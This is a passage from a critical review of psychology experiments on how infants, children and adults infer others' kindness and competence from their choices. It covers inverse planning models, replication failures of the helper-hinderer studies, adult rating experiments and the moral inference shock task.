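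Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested toddlers between 17 and 28 months old. Of the 16 who made a usable choice, 15 took the competent puppet. This shows that they noticed a difference between the puppets, but the less competent puppet also took longer and pressed more often, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which cue mattered. A toddler who preferred whichever puppet started the music sooner would have made the same choice.

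In the second experiment, a parent asked each puppet for help with the toy after the demonstrations, and each said no. Among the two-year-olds, 12 of 16 still chose to play with the competent puppet. The three-year-olds, whose number the paper gives as 23 in one place and 26 in another, divided about evenly. An even split shows only that the earlier preference had gone, not that it had reversed, as the paper's abstract says. The three-year-olds might also have forgotten which puppet was which, so the researchers tested another group of the same age. This time the parent asked each puppet whether it had a toy like this at home, so that "no" was not a refusal to help. Six of the eight children chose the competent puppet, a result that could be due to chance.

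Choosing a playmate is an imperfect measure of λ, since a child may have good reasons to play with someone who is skilled but not especially kind. The journal version, *Not So Innocent* (2015), separates children's preferences from their judgements of niceness. After both agents had refused to help, children still preferred the more competent one but inferred that the less competent one was nicer, which is the direction the theory predicts.

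Children could judge the less competent puppet nicer out of sympathy for its struggles, rather than by reasoning about costs. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would need to ask children which puppet is nicer when neither has refused anything. If the refusals matter, children's tendency to choose the less competent puppet should weaken or disappear.

### Leaving a choice for someone else

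A person can also show concern for others indirectly. If a bowl holds two apples and a pear, taking an apple leaves the next person a choice, but taking the pear doesn't. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Leaving a Choice for Others*, studied how 566 children aged four to six judge such acts. By age six, children in both the United States and China thought better of a character who left a choice of snacks.

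The six-year-olds did so only when the characters could have acted differently, which is good evidence that children of this age consider what someone could have done. An observer who reasons backwards from a choice has to consider the alternatives, because an actor with only one option would take it whatever her λ was. If the children had merely liked whichever character appeared next to more variety, the alternatives would not have affected their responses.

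The age at which this appears is less certain. The first of the preregistered studies in *Prosocial Choices* tested 372 mostly Dutch children aged 6 to 12, who watched characters leave other people's options open or limit them, and only the older children showed the effect.

An actor's own preferences also affect how observers judge her. In *Satisfying personal preference or being considerate?*, Li, Zang and Zhao asked Han Chinese children aged four to nine, and adults, about characters whose preferences they sometimes knew. When the character preferred the unique item, and so had to give it up to leave someone else a choice, children increasingly with age rated leaving a choice as nicer than not leaving one. When she preferred one of the identical items, neither children nor adults rated the two actions differently.

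The formula explains only part of this. The character gives up nothing by taking one of the identical items when she wanted it anyway, so observers should give her little credit. But if she takes the unique item when she would have preferred another, she leaves both herself and the next person worse off, so observers should suspect ill will. People apparently didn't, and they may have assumed that she wanted a change, or they may not look for spite in a choice of fruit.

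### Whether infants prefer helpers

The best-known claim about early judgements of character comes from a 2007 study by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom. Infants aged six and ten months watched a character try and fail to climb a hill. A helper then pushed it up, and a hinderer pushed it down. When offered both, most infants reached for the helper. Infants also chose the helper over a neutral character, and the neutral character over the hinderer.

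*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012) proposes a simpler explanation, that infants liked whichever character they associated with the climber's bouncing at the top of the hill. In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, Hamlin (2015) tested the bouncing against a social cue, the direction of the climber's gaze. Infants' preference for the helper depended on the climber gazing towards its goal, not on the bouncing. Infants may need that gaze to understand that the climber is trying to get up the hill, and pushing it uphill helps only if it is.

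Other laboratories had trouble reproducing infants' preference for helpers. In *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015) twice repeated a study in which 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen the puppet that helped another open a box. They did not find the preference either time. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper.

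Small studies can easily miss a real preference. Margoni and Surian, in *Infants' Evaluation of Prosocial and Antisocial Agents*, pooled published and unpublished results and estimated that about two infants in three choose the kinder character. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, an updated analysis of 4,036 infants, estimates the rate at 64%. In a study of 24 infants, at least 18 must choose the helper for a significant result on a standard two-sided test. If the true rate were 64%, such a study would reach that number less than one time in five.

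The largest replication, *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025), tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories using the hill scene and included 567 of them in the analysis. The infants were between five and a half and ten and a half months old. In the social condition, 49% chose the helper. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 56% chose the one that had pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%. A study this large would very likely have detected a true rate of 64%, so a small sample can't explain the result.

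The pooled figure of 64% covers many other scenes, including ones about comforting and fairness, so infants may prefer kind characters in some of them even if they show no such preference in the hill scene. But the updated analysis found smaller effects in larger samples, which is a reason to suspect that 64% is too high, although the analysis found no evidence of publication bias.

A recent positive result came from a different scene and measure. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) showed 24 infants videos of a bear that lost its ball. One rabbit always gave the ball back and the other always ran off with it. When both rabbits appeared together, infants looked at the helper for 10.1 seconds on average and at the hinderer for 6.6, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helper. This supports a preference for the helper in that scene, but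 the study measured looking rather than reaching, and it doesn't resolve the doubts about the hill result.

These failures weaken the case that infants judge character, but they don't count against the experiments on barriers and ramps, which tested what infants expect an agent to do rather than whom infants like. Even if infants reliably preferred helpers, they might not have inferred a trait. Several teams cited by Woo and colleagues found that infants expected an agent to behave similarly towards someone new, but Pepe and colleagues did not.

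### Rankings and quantities

Most of these experiments can check only the order of two judgements. In the worked example, the estimate of λ was 0.17 after Ruth's refusal and 0.32 after Tom's, but any theory in which refusing an easy request looks worse than refusing a hard one would also predict that Tom seems nicer. To test the numbers, researchers would have to vary the cost and the benefit in several steps and measure how much each step changed a child's opinion. This is difficult because infants lose interest after a few scenes and each child usually makes only one choice. Researchers also don't know how much harder a tall barrier looks to an infant than a medium one, so they can adjust the costs in a model to fit the results.

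An actor who behaves inconsistently can test more than a simple ranking, because the observer has to combine conflicting evidence. If λ stays the same, a Bayesian observer who sees four kind acts and one unkind act should reach the same estimate regardless of their order. Woo and colleagues tried this with their rabbits, one of which acted the same way five times, while the other acted the opposite way four times and like the first rabbit once.

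When the odd act came last, 48 infants looked at the more helpful rabbit for an average of 12.0 seconds and at the other for 9.6. But the more helpful rabbit's average share of their looking was 54%, not reliably above half, and only 27 of the infants looked at it longer. They also didn't look reliably longer at the odd act, so they may not have noticed it. When the odd act came first, 69 infants showed no preference, and 35 of them looked longer at the more helpful rabbit. Infants may give more weight to what they see first, or any inconsistency may confuse them. Difficulty with inconsistent characters seems to last well beyond infancy. Woo and colleagues describe a study by Yucel and colleagues in which four-year-olds preferred a consistently kind character to a consistently unkind one, but did not reliably distinguish either from a character who was sometimes kind and sometimes not.

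## Experiments in which adults judge someone from one or a few choices

Adults, unlike infants, can watch dozens of scenes and rate the actor in each on a scale, so researchers can test a model's numerical predictions as well as its rankings of the actors.

In most of these experiments, participants see what an actor chose and what else the actor could have chosen, and then rate how much the actor cares about someone or how able the actor seems. The researchers correlate the average rating of each scene with their model's predictions. They then do the same for simpler rival models, which often leave out one part of the reasoning, such as accounting for what the actor knew.

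Participants need to see the alternatives because an observer learns little from a choice between nearly identical options. People seem to understand this. Hurwitz and Schachner, in *People use inverse planning to rationally seek social information from objects*, told participants that a stranger had picked one object from each of two sets, and asked which pick would help them learn more about the stranger. Participants favoured picks from larger sets over picks from smaller ones, and picks from sets of mixed styles over picks from sets that differed only in colour.

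The correlation between a model's predictions and people's ratings shows whether the two rise and fall together from scene to scene, but not whether people draw conclusions as strong as the model predicts. If participants changed their opinions exactly half as much as the model predicted in every scene, the correlation would still be 1.

### Leaving snacks for someone else

Davis and colleagues ran four experiments, each with 40 adults in the United States, in which an actor has first pick of some snacks and another person gets whatever remains. The actor never does the other person a direct favour, so participants can judge her only by what she takes for herself.

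Suppose a box holds two brownies and two cupcakes. Ruth, who prefers brownies, takes two treats and Tom gets the other two. Say a treat of someone's preferred kind is worth 3 to them, a treat of the other kind is worth 1, and a second treat of the same kind is worth half as much as the first.

| What Ruth takes | Worth to Ruth | Worth to Tom if he prefers cupcakes | Average worth to Tom if he is equally likely to prefer either |
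|---|---|---|---|
| Two brownies | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| One of each | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If Ruth doesn't know what Tom likes, taking one of each leaves her 0.5 worse off and him 1 better off on average, which suggests that her λ is above 0.5. But if she knows that he prefers cupcakes, taking one of each leaves them both worse off than if she took both brownies.

Participants' judgements reversed in the same way. When the actor didn't know the other person's tastes, participants thought she was considerate if she took one of each and more selfish if she took both brownies. When she knew that he preferred cupcakes, they thought she didn't care about him if she took one of each, and that she cared about both him and herself if she took the brownies. Leaving someone a choice, which six-year-olds already approve of, therefore seems to count as considerate mainly when the actor doesn't know what the other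 person wants.

In the first experiment, participants saw 24 such scenes and rated how much the actor valued her own preferences and how much she valued the other person's. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.89. However, the instructions stated that the actor had to share two of the treats, which may have drawn attention to the other person. In the second experiment, the actor took two snacks during a morning shift, knowing that a colleague would come in for the afternoon. Participants had to infer each person's tastes from what that person had bought on their last five visits to a bakery. The correlation was 0.87.

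The third experiment tested whether people reason in the same way about a general disposition. The actor didn't know which colleague would get the remaining snacks. In some cases she knew what her colleagues usually preferred, and in others she didn't know that either. The correlation was 0.91. This suggests that people reason similarly about kindness to one person and kindness to people in general. But no participant had to carry a judgement over from one person to another, so the experiment doesn't show that someone who sees Ruth being kind to Tom will expect her to be kind to anybody else.

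Davis and colleagues compared their model with three simpler ones. The first assumed that a second brownie was as good as the first. The second judged the actor only by how much she had given up, and the third only by how much the other person had gained. All three did significantly worse in the first experiment, and again in the next two:

| Model | Correlation, second experiment | Correlation, third experiment |
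|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| A second treat is as good as the first | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Actor's sacrifice only | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Other person's gain only | 0.01 | 0.35 |

The case where Ruth takes both brownies, knowing that Tom prefers cupcakes, shows why the sacrifice model and the model based on Tom's gain fail. Ruth gives up nothing, so the sacrifice model predicts that people will judge her very selfish. Tom gets the best possible pair, so the model based on his gain predicts that people will think she cares much more about him than about herself. Participants thought she cared about both herself and Tom.

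The scenes in the second experiment may have favoured the full model. The researchers chose 25 of the 1,386 possible scenes so that the model's predictions would range from very selfish to very altruistic, and a wide range of predictions tends to raise a correlation. But they didn't select the scenes in the first and third experiments this way, and the results were similar. They had also used a pilot study to set the model's noise level and how much it discounted second treats, so they had less opportunity to adjust the model to the ratings it was meant to predict.

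The fourth experiment reversed the question. Participants learned how much the actor cared about the other person compared with herself, and saw her take two items from a box of two burgers and two veggie wraps. They then judged whether she knew what the other person liked and, if she did, what she thought he liked. When an actor who preferred burgers and cared more about the other person took both burgers, participants inferred that she thought he preferred the wraps. When an actor who put herself first did the same, they inferred that she probably didn't know his tastes, since she would have taken the burgers anyway. Observers who already think the actor is caring can therefore explain a choice that looks greedy by her beliefs about what the other person likes.

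The model's predictions correlated with these judgements at 0.91. The correlation fell to 0.56 without the assumption that caring people are more likely to know the other person's tastes. A model that used only this assumption reached 0.46.

### When giving more looks less generous

Participants in the snack experiments knew exactly what the actor could have taken, but observers often don't know how much someone had to give. Horner, Btesh and colleagues studied this problem in *When giving more makes you look worse*, with 129 adults from the United Kingdom and the United States. In each scene, an imaginary person drew a ball from a raffle machine, received either $20 or $100 depending on its colour, and then gave the participant anywhere from none to all of the money. The participant saw how much they were given and rated how much the giver cared about them on a scale from 1 to 7. In half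 of the 24 scenes, the participant couldn't see which sum the giver had received.

A Bayesian observer who doesn't know how much money people started with should sometimes give a lower rating to someone who gives more. Suppose each giver starts with either $20 or $100, and the observer would give a rating of 6 to someone who gave all of $20, 3 to someone who gave $20 out of $100, and 3.2 to someone who gave $25 out of $100. If she thinks a $20 gift is equally likely to have come from either kind of giver, she should rate the giver at 4.5. A $25 gift must have come from someone who had $100, so she should rate that giver at 3.2.

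The observer should also consider the size of the gift when she judges how much the giver probably had. If people rarely give away everything they have, a $20 gift is some evidence that the giver had $100. This lowers her rating for a $20 gift, but the rating stays above the one for a $25 gift as long as she thinks there is a reasonable chance that the giver had only $20.

When participants could not see how much money a giver had, they rated the giver lower for giving $25 than for giving $20. When they could see the sum, they always rated givers higher for larger gifts. For gifts below $25, participants rated givers whose sum was hidden lower than those visibly giving out of $20 and higher than those visibly giving out of $100. Across all 48 combinations of gift, sum, visibility and odds, the model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.96.

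Participants gave much less weight to the odds. The machine held ten balls. For one group of participants, eight were worth $20 and two were worth $100, and for a second group the numbers were reversed. The chance that a giver had received $100 was 0.2 for the first group and 0.8 for the second, but the two groups' ratings of hidden givers did not differ reliably. In the best-fitting version of the model, participants behaved as if the chances were about 0.41 and 0.61. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. Where most people are poor, it could make people unfair to small donors, because they would overestimate the chance that a donor is rich and stingy.

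The correlation of 0.96 is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because Horner and colleagues fitted five parameters, and six cut-off points for converting λ into a rating, to the same ratings the model had to explain. After seeing the data, they also switched to a version of the model in which each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, because it fitted better. In the best fit, the average λ that participants expected before seeing a gift was −0.55, which would mean they expected givers to wish them ill. The researchers suspect that this value is an artifact of the fitting procedure. The model did almost as well when they forced the value to be positive, so a good overall fit doesn't guarantee that each parameter describes the participants.

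The drop between gifts of $20 and $25 is better evidence, since the researchers had predicted it from the logic of the task. But it depends on the giver having had one of only two possible sums. Horner and colleagues don't expect larger gifts to look worse in every case where wealth is uncertain. If a giver could have had any amount between $20 and $100, an extra $5 would reveal much less.

### Anger, intimacy and punishment

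An observer's estimate of λ may also affect how she feels. In Quillien and colleagues' forecasting experiments, participants rated their anger and gratitude towards each imaginary acquaintance before predicting what that acquaintance would do next. Among the five who took the money, participants were angrier at those whose choices implied a lower λ, although the totals were the same for all five. After the researchers controlled for whether an acquaintance had given or taken, a fall of one standard deviation in λ went with a rise in anger of 0.44 standard deviations in the online sample and 0.73 in the student sample. In the researchers' example, you would be much angrier at a woman who ruined your scarf by wiping tomato juice off her face than at one who ruined it to stop her child's wound from bleeding. Gratitude hardly depended on λ after the same adjustment, but more than half of the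 gratitude ratings for generous acquaintances were already at the top of the scale, so an effect could easily have gone undetected.

There is more to a relationship than λ. Two colleagues may care a good deal about each other's success and still not want to bite into the same burrito. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, add a cost for this kind of discomfort:

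discomfort = risk × (1 − I)^γ

Here risk is how much an action exposes two people to each other, and I is the intimacy of their relationship, from 0 (very formal) to 1 (very close). The exponent γ controls how discomfort falls as intimacy grows. The model treats the pair as a single actor and subtracts discomfort and physical effort from the value of what they want.

Across six experiments, 1,554 adults in the United States read about pairs who, for example, left a food truck without eating, fetched a knife to divide a burrito, or took bites from the same burrito. Participants inferred that pairs who shared bites were close, but less strongly if the pair badly wanted the burrito or would have had to go far for a knife. When participants already knew the pair's relationship, they took sharing bites as stronger evidence of hunger if the relationship was formal than if it was intimate. The model's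 predictions correlated with participants' average changes in opinion at about 0.99, both for food and for other forms of exposure, such as sleeping under one blanket or describing a painful breakup. A model based on discomfort alone correctly predicted that sharing bites suggests intimacy, but not that hunger or a distant knife weakens the inference.

Chen and colleagues used a language model to list what each pair could have done instead and to score every option for risk and effort. Their results therefore concern how people combine risk and effort, not how they think of the alternatives. The researchers also changed how much weight the model gave to some alternatives after examining its errors, so part of the close fit comes from that adjustment.

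When observers see someone punished, they can revise their opinions of both the punisher and the punished act. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, invented societies in which, for instance, an authority catches someone "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of that person's "jats". In their model, the authority weighs its own gains and losses, the harm to the person, and how well the punishment fits the wrong. The weight on the harm works much like λ and is negative if the authority is biased against the person. When participants believed the act was wrong, an authority that punished it seemed to care more about justice. When they believed the act was harmless, the same punishment made the authority seem unjust and biased. If they knew nothing about the act but trusted the authority, they concluded from the punishment that the act was wrong.

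Observers who reason in this way can watch the same events and still disagree. In another experiment, participants saw an authority harshly punish four people for daxing on four consecutive days. One group had first learned that daxing was wrong, and another that it was harmless. Afterwards, the two groups' average ratings of how wrong it was still differed by 2.0 points on a seven-point scale. Neither group had known anything about the authority's motives at the start, but their ratings of how much it cared about justice now differed by 1.7 points. A third group, who began with no opinion of daxing but trusted the authority, ended up close to the first group on both questions. The model assumes that the authority isn't punishing to send a message, though Radkani and colleagues point out that real authorities often punish for that reason.

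### How intelligent someone seems

Competence also includes how well someone plans, which can differ from how well the plan turns out because of luck. Kryven, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Outcome or Strategy?*, separated the quality of a plan from its outcome using short films of a mouse searching a maze for a treat. Their model compares the mouse's route with those of various planners. Some search efficiently, while others forget where they have been or move partly at random. The model gives a higher score to planners that would find treats with less effort over many mazes.

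Twelve people watched 30 films of mice looking for a treat and rated each mouse's intelligence from 1 to 5. Efficient mice scored 4.7 when they found the treat quickly and 4.6 when they were unlucky and had to search longer. A mouse that headed for the treat as if it already knew the location scored 3.9. Participants rewarded good planning and gave little credit for luck. The model's ranking accounted for 54% of the variation in ratings, compared with 31% for two simple cues: how many moves the mouse made and how often it went back over the same ground.

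In the second experiment, with 30 people online, the ranking explained 35% of the variation and the two cues explained 36%. The paper's abstract says the model explains judgements better than such cues, but this was true only in the first experiment. The participants seemed to fall into two groups. Nineteen responded to the quality of the search but not to luck. The other 11 rated efficient mice about 1.5 points higher when the mice were lucky. When the film stopped before the mouse had found the treat, these participants rated good and bad decisions about the same.

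In *Plans or Outcomes*, a later paper with three maze experiments, Kryven, Ullman and colleagues again found that people used both plans and outcomes as evidence. Participants still judged mice by their planning when they couldn't see how the search ended. The weight each person gave to plans and outcomes correlated with their capacity for cognitive reflection. The researchers suggest that people judge by plans when they have enough information and mental capacity, and fall back on outcomes when they don't.

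### Could simple cues do as well?

The second maze experiment supports the main objection to this research, that people may rely on simple cues that happen to agree with the models. An observer can count how often a mouse retraces its steps without a theory of how mice plan. Similarly, someone might think well of people who give a lot or sacrifice a lot without estimating anyone's λ.

Quillien and colleagues ruled out the simplest cue of this kind, the total each acquaintance had given or taken. But a slightly better rule would also have distinguished between the acquaintances. For each giver, a participant could have picked the decision in which the giver sacrificed the most per dollar the participant received. The giver with the highest estimated λ gave up $29 to provide $29, a ratio of 1, while the one with the lowest gave up $5 to provide $35, a ratio of 0.14. For each taker, the participant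 could have picked the decision in which the taker gained the least per dollar the participant missed out on. Within each group of five, this rule ranks the acquaintances exactly as the ideal observer does, without using probabilities. However, it doesn't specify how far to adjust a prediction, and the participants' predictions also matched the ideal observer's well in size.

To test whether people rely on a simple cue, researchers usually find scenes where the cue and the model predict different judgments. Someone who believed that larger gifts always show more kindness would not rate a hidden giver lower for $25 than for $20. Someone who judged actors only by how much they sacrificed would think Ruth selfish for taking both brownies, even when Tom wanted the cupcakes. In both cases, participants' judgments matched the model's predictions.

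How much such a comparison shows depends on how good the alternative models are. Horner and colleagues' alternatives used only the size of the gift and ignored how much the giver had, even when participants could see it, so they were bound to do badly. A rule based on the fraction of the money given would have been harder to beat. But when participants can't see how much the giver had, using that rule requires them to guess the amount and allow for error in the guess, which is most of what the Bayesian model does.

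Predicting judgements in new circumstances without refitting the model is harder. Radkani and colleagues fitted their model to one experiment with 358 people, then used the same settings to predict how beliefs would change in two more, with 535 and 361 new participants. The new experiments introduced authorities who were allies or rivals of the person they punished, and punishments that cost or benefited the authority. The researchers compared their model with regressions that predicted each belief separately, using either the harm to the punished person alone or that harm and the consequences for the authority.

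| Belief | Correlation, inverse planning | Correlation, better of the two regressions |
|---|---|---|
| How wrong the act was | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| How much the authority cared about justice | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Whether the authority was biased | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| How selfish the authority was | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The model did better on all four, but its predictions about selfishness were the weakest. Participants thought authorities who made unjust choices were more selfish, regardless of what they stood to gain, and the model did not predict this. People may have a general sense that someone has a bad character, which affects all their ratings of that person and would itself be a simple cue.

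Chen and colleagues ran a similar test. They estimated the weights on reward, effort and discomfort from the food experiments and applied them to stories about blankets, hairbrushes and secrets. The correlation was 0.977, almost as high as when they estimated the weights directly from those stories. By contrast, the cue-based alternative in *Help or Hinder* did much worse when the scenes changed.

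These results count against the particular cues that researchers have tested, but they don't rule out a larger set of cues learned from experience, such as "leave a choice, unless you know what they like". Each such exception, though, brings in another part of the inverse planning model, such as the actor's knowledge or the other person's tastes. A list of cues long enough to match people's judgements in all these experiments might differ from inverse planning mainly in how the mind does the calculation.

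### Imaginary stakes and average answers

Participants in these studies judged imaginary people and lost nothing by trusting the wrong one. The researchers also told them most of what they needed to know, often in a sentence or a simple picture. At work, Maria would have to notice for herself that Ruth had built the spreadsheet, and she might be too busy to think about it. If people judge others by outcomes when they lack information or attention, as the maze experiments suggest, the models may describe careful judgements better than everyday ones.

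The samples were also narrow. Nearly all the participants lived in the United States, with some in the United Kingdom and a dozen at a Canadian university, and most took part online. Chen and colleagues note that in some cultures even people who aren't close ordinarily share a dish or greet a new acquaintance with a kiss, so an observer there would learn less from these actions about how close two people are.

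Most of the highest correlations are for average answers, and averaging cancels out differences between people. In Quillien and colleagues' online sample, a typical individual's answers matched the ideal observer's less closely than the average answers did. An average can also suggest a way of thinking that nobody uses. If half the participants judged a mouse only by its planning and the other half only by its luck, the average ratings would look as though everyone had weighed both.

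## Experiments in which people learn about someone over many choices

Researchers can learn more from an observer who watches the same person choose dozens of times than from one who sees a single scene. They can check whether each new choice shifts her opinion by the amount that Bayes' rule prescribes, which depends on how certain she already was. They can also give her money afterwards and see how much of it she entrusts to that person.

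### The moral inference task

In *Beliefs about bad people are volatile* (Siegel, Mathys and colleagues, 2018), 38 people in a laboratory learned about two agents, called Decider A and Decider B. Each agent made 50 choices between two options. One option brought the agent more money but gave another person a larger number of painful electric shocks, and the other brought less money and fewer shocks. Participants predicted each choice and then saw what the agent chose. After every third choice, they rated the agent's character from 0 ("nasty") to 100 ("nice") and their uncertainty about that rating, also from 0 to 100.

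A computer program generated the choices. The value to an agent of the more harmful option was

V = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ (kappa) is the agent's aversion to causing harm, from 0 to 1. The softmax rule turned V into a probability of choosing that option. An agent is indifferent when each extra shock earns it κ/(1 − κ). The "bad" agent had a κ of 0.3, so its price was about £0.43 per shock, while the "good" agent had a κ of 0.7 and a price of about £2.33. This price does the same job as λ, since it is the weight on another person's pain relative to the agent's own money.

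If the harmful option brought £10 more for 10 more shocks, V would be 4 for the bad agent and −4 for the good one. But the bad agent would refuse £3 for 10 shocks, and the good agent would accept £15 for 5 shocks. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018) report in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* that the same equation describes how real people choose in this situation. On average, people want more money to shock someone else than to shock themselves.

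The researchers' model of the participants represents a belief about κ as a bell curve, with a mean (the current estimate) and a variance (the uncertainty). After each choice, the estimate moves by an amount proportional to

uncertainty × prediction error

The prediction error is the gap between what the agent did and what the participant expected. A participant who is twice as uncertain moves her estimate twice as far after the same prediction error.

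Her uncertainty would normally keep shrinking as she saw more choices, but the model assumes she allows for κ to drift slightly between choices, in random steps with variance exp(ω). If ω is high, she never becomes very certain, and recent choices count for more than old ones. The researchers estimated ω separately for each participant and each agent.

### Less certainty about bad agents

Participants learned about both agents well. Their final estimates of κ averaged 0.33 for the bad agent and 0.68 for the good one. But ω was higher for the bad agent, and participants said they were more uncertain about its character (29 out of 100, compared with 21). Siegel and colleagues found the same asymmetry in moral character in a series of online experiments:

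| Participants | What they learned about | ω, bad or low-skill agent | ω, good or high-skill agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | Moral character | −3.78 | −4.21 |
| 163 | Moral character | −3.41 | −3.88 |
| 135 | Moral character, with less consistent agents | −3.47 | −3.97 |
| 109 | Moral character | −4.39 | −4.71 |
| 111 | Basketball skill | −4.73 | −4.66 |
| 189 | Moral character | −4.12 | −4.43 |
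| The same 189 | Basketball skill of the bad and good agents | −4.22 | −4.33 |
| 364 | Moral character, before the agent changed | −3.56 | −3.93 |

The difference is reliable but moderate. In the experiment with 163 people, the random steps had about 60% more variance for the bad agent than for the good agent. By the researchers' conversion, however, a gap of about this size changes the average variance of beliefs by only about 20%. Character ratings changed from one rating to the next by an average of 9.8 points for the bad agent and 7.9 for the good agent.

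The choices don't explain the asymmetry. For every trial that revealed a lot about one agent, the researchers included another that revealed equally much about the other. In the laboratory experiment, the gap in ω was 0.433 for participants but only 0.015 for an ideal Bayesian observer. Models with a learning rate that stays fixed regardless of the learner's uncertainty fitted participants' predictions less well. When the researchers simulated people who learned that way, the asymmetry was reversed.

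Siegel and colleagues argue that loosely held beliefs about bad people are useful. People sometimes do harm by mistake, and an observer who quickly settles on a bad opinion may lose a good friend or partner. In simulations of repeated games, strategies that sometimes forgive a betrayal do better than strategies that never forgive. An observer also has good reason to keep paying attention to someone who might hurt her.

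In a test of this idea, 364 people watched an agent whose κ rose or fell by 0.2 for its last 6 choices out of 36. Ratings of initially bad agents changed more than ratings of initially good ones (19.0 points, compared with 14.9), mainly because participants responded more when a bad agent improved than when a good agent did. This may partly be because ratings of the good agent had little room to rise, since participants in the earlier experiments already rated it at about 80 out of 100. Ratings also changed about twice as much when an agent got worse as when it got better (22.1 points, compared with 11.5).

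### Why bad agents might be different

The asymmetry does not seem to arise because people expect kindness and are therefore more surprised by a bad agent. When 30 other people predicted what most people would choose, their answers implied an average κ of 0.445, which did not differ reliably from the midpoint of 0.5. That sample is small, but the experiment with 364 people supports the same conclusion. Its participants learned at the start that the average person wanted $1 per shock, which corresponds to a κ of 0.5, and the asymmetry still appeared.

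Older research suggested that bad acts reveal more about character than good ones, because bad people often behave well but good people rarely behave badly. This could explain why a single theft can outweigh many kindnesses, but not the result here, because the researchers made the two agents' choices equally revealing. They also avoided extreme acts, so the finding may not apply to crimes such as assault or murder.

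When participants predicted how quickly basketball players would score points, they were about equally certain about weak and strong players, so poor performance alone does not seem to make people less certain. In a further experiment, participants learned about the character and basketball skill of two agents who played about equally well. They were less certain about the bad agent's skill as well as its character, although the gap in ω was only a third as large for skill. This suggests that the effect comes from thinking of someone as bad, and not only from seeing bad acts.

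### Borderline personality disorder

People with borderline personality disorder often have unstable relationships and find it hard to trust or forgive others. In *A Computational Phenotype of Disrupted Moral Inference in Borderline Personality Disorder*, Siegel, Curwell-Parry and colleagues (2020) gave the shock task to 20 untreated patients, 23 patients who had completed a form of group therapy called a democratic therapeutic community, and 106 people without the disorder.

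The main difference was in the learning rate, which is how far a participant's belief moves after a given surprise. Compared with people without the disorder, untreated patients learned more slowly about the bad agent and slightly faster about the good one. They also reported less uncertainty about the bad agent. Their average ratings of the agents' characters were no different, so those ratings alone would not have revealed the difference in learning.

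Treated patients learned about the bad agent faster than untreated patients and were less certain about it. This doesn't show that the therapy caused the difference, because treatment was not randomly assigned. Patients who found the therapy unhelpful could also leave early, so those who completed it may have differed from the start. The groups were small, and the analysis appears to treat each person's many responses as independent observations, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

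Untreated patients also expected the agents to be nastier before seeing any choices. A bad agent would then surprise them less, which could explain part of the difference between them and people without the disorder. But this can't easily explain the difference between the two patient groups, whose expectations were similar.

Story, Smith and colleagues (2023) propose a different model in *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation*. An observer can place someone on a continuous scale, but she can also decide that the person is entirely good or entirely bad. She then blames circumstances for anything that doesn't fit, until the evidence against her view becomes too strong. At that point, she may switch to the opposite extreme.

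A simplified example shows how this can follow from Bayes' rule. Suppose Maria is 95% sure that Tom is kind. An unkind Tom would snap at her on half of all days, and a kind Tom only on a bad day, which is one day in ten. If he snaps at her once, she should still be 79% sure that he is kind. If he does it again on another day, her confidence should fall to 43%, and after a third time to 13%. If she had started at 50%, her confidence would have fallen to 17% after the first incident.

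Story and colleagues fitted their model to people's impressions and found that healthy participants tended to put others in the "good" category. This provides another explanation for the asymmetry in the shock task, which is that beliefs about good agents are unusually firm and beliefs about bad agents are ordinary. The basketball results count slightly against this explanation, because ω for basketball players was close to ω for good agents, which suggests that bad agents are the exception. But different people judged the basketball players, and skill may not be a fair comparison. A better test would add an agent with a κ of 0.5.

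Participants with borderline personality disorder used both extreme categories more, and divided their use more equally between the two. This fits the untreated patients' firm beliefs about the bad agent. It fits less well with their faster learning about the good agent, unless some of them changed their minds abruptly and this appeared as fast learning in the earlier model.

### Scales or types

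Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, also tested whether people sort others into types. In their first experiment, 83 students watched four computer-controlled characters choose between two ways of dividing points with another player. Each character gave fixed weights to its own points and to the other player's:

- The utilitarian character gave a weight of 1 to both.
- The selfish character cared only about its own points.
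- The competitive character gave a weight of 1 to its own points and −1 to the other player's.
- The masochistic character gave a weight of −1 to its own points and ignored the other player's.

On each of 160 trials, a student watched a character make one choice and then predicted its next one, without finding out whether the prediction was right. A single choice rarely identified a character. For example, three of the four characters would take an option that gave them 4 more points and the other player 2 more.

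After each choice, the Utility Bayesian Model does the same calculation as the table of λ values for Ruth and Tom, but with 441 combinations of the two weights instead of three values of λ.

Stanley and colleagues compared models by their total loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the students' actual predictions. Dividing the loss by the 13,280 predictions gives the typical probability (technically, the geometric mean) that each model gave to what a student predicted:

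| Model | Total loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Utility Bayesian Model | 5,811 | 65% |
| Best model with a few types | about 8,470 | 53% |
| Never learns from choices | 10,684 | 45% |
| Uses only the last choice | 12,058 | 40% |
| Two types, good and evil | 14,640 | 33% |
| Knows the actual four types and their frequencies | 17,381 | 27% |

A model that always predicted 50% would have a loss of about 9,205, so beating the last four models in the table shows very little. The comparison with the best type-based model is more informative, because the researchers searched more than 15,000 sets of types to find it. The scores include no penalty for extra adjustable settings, but the gap is large.

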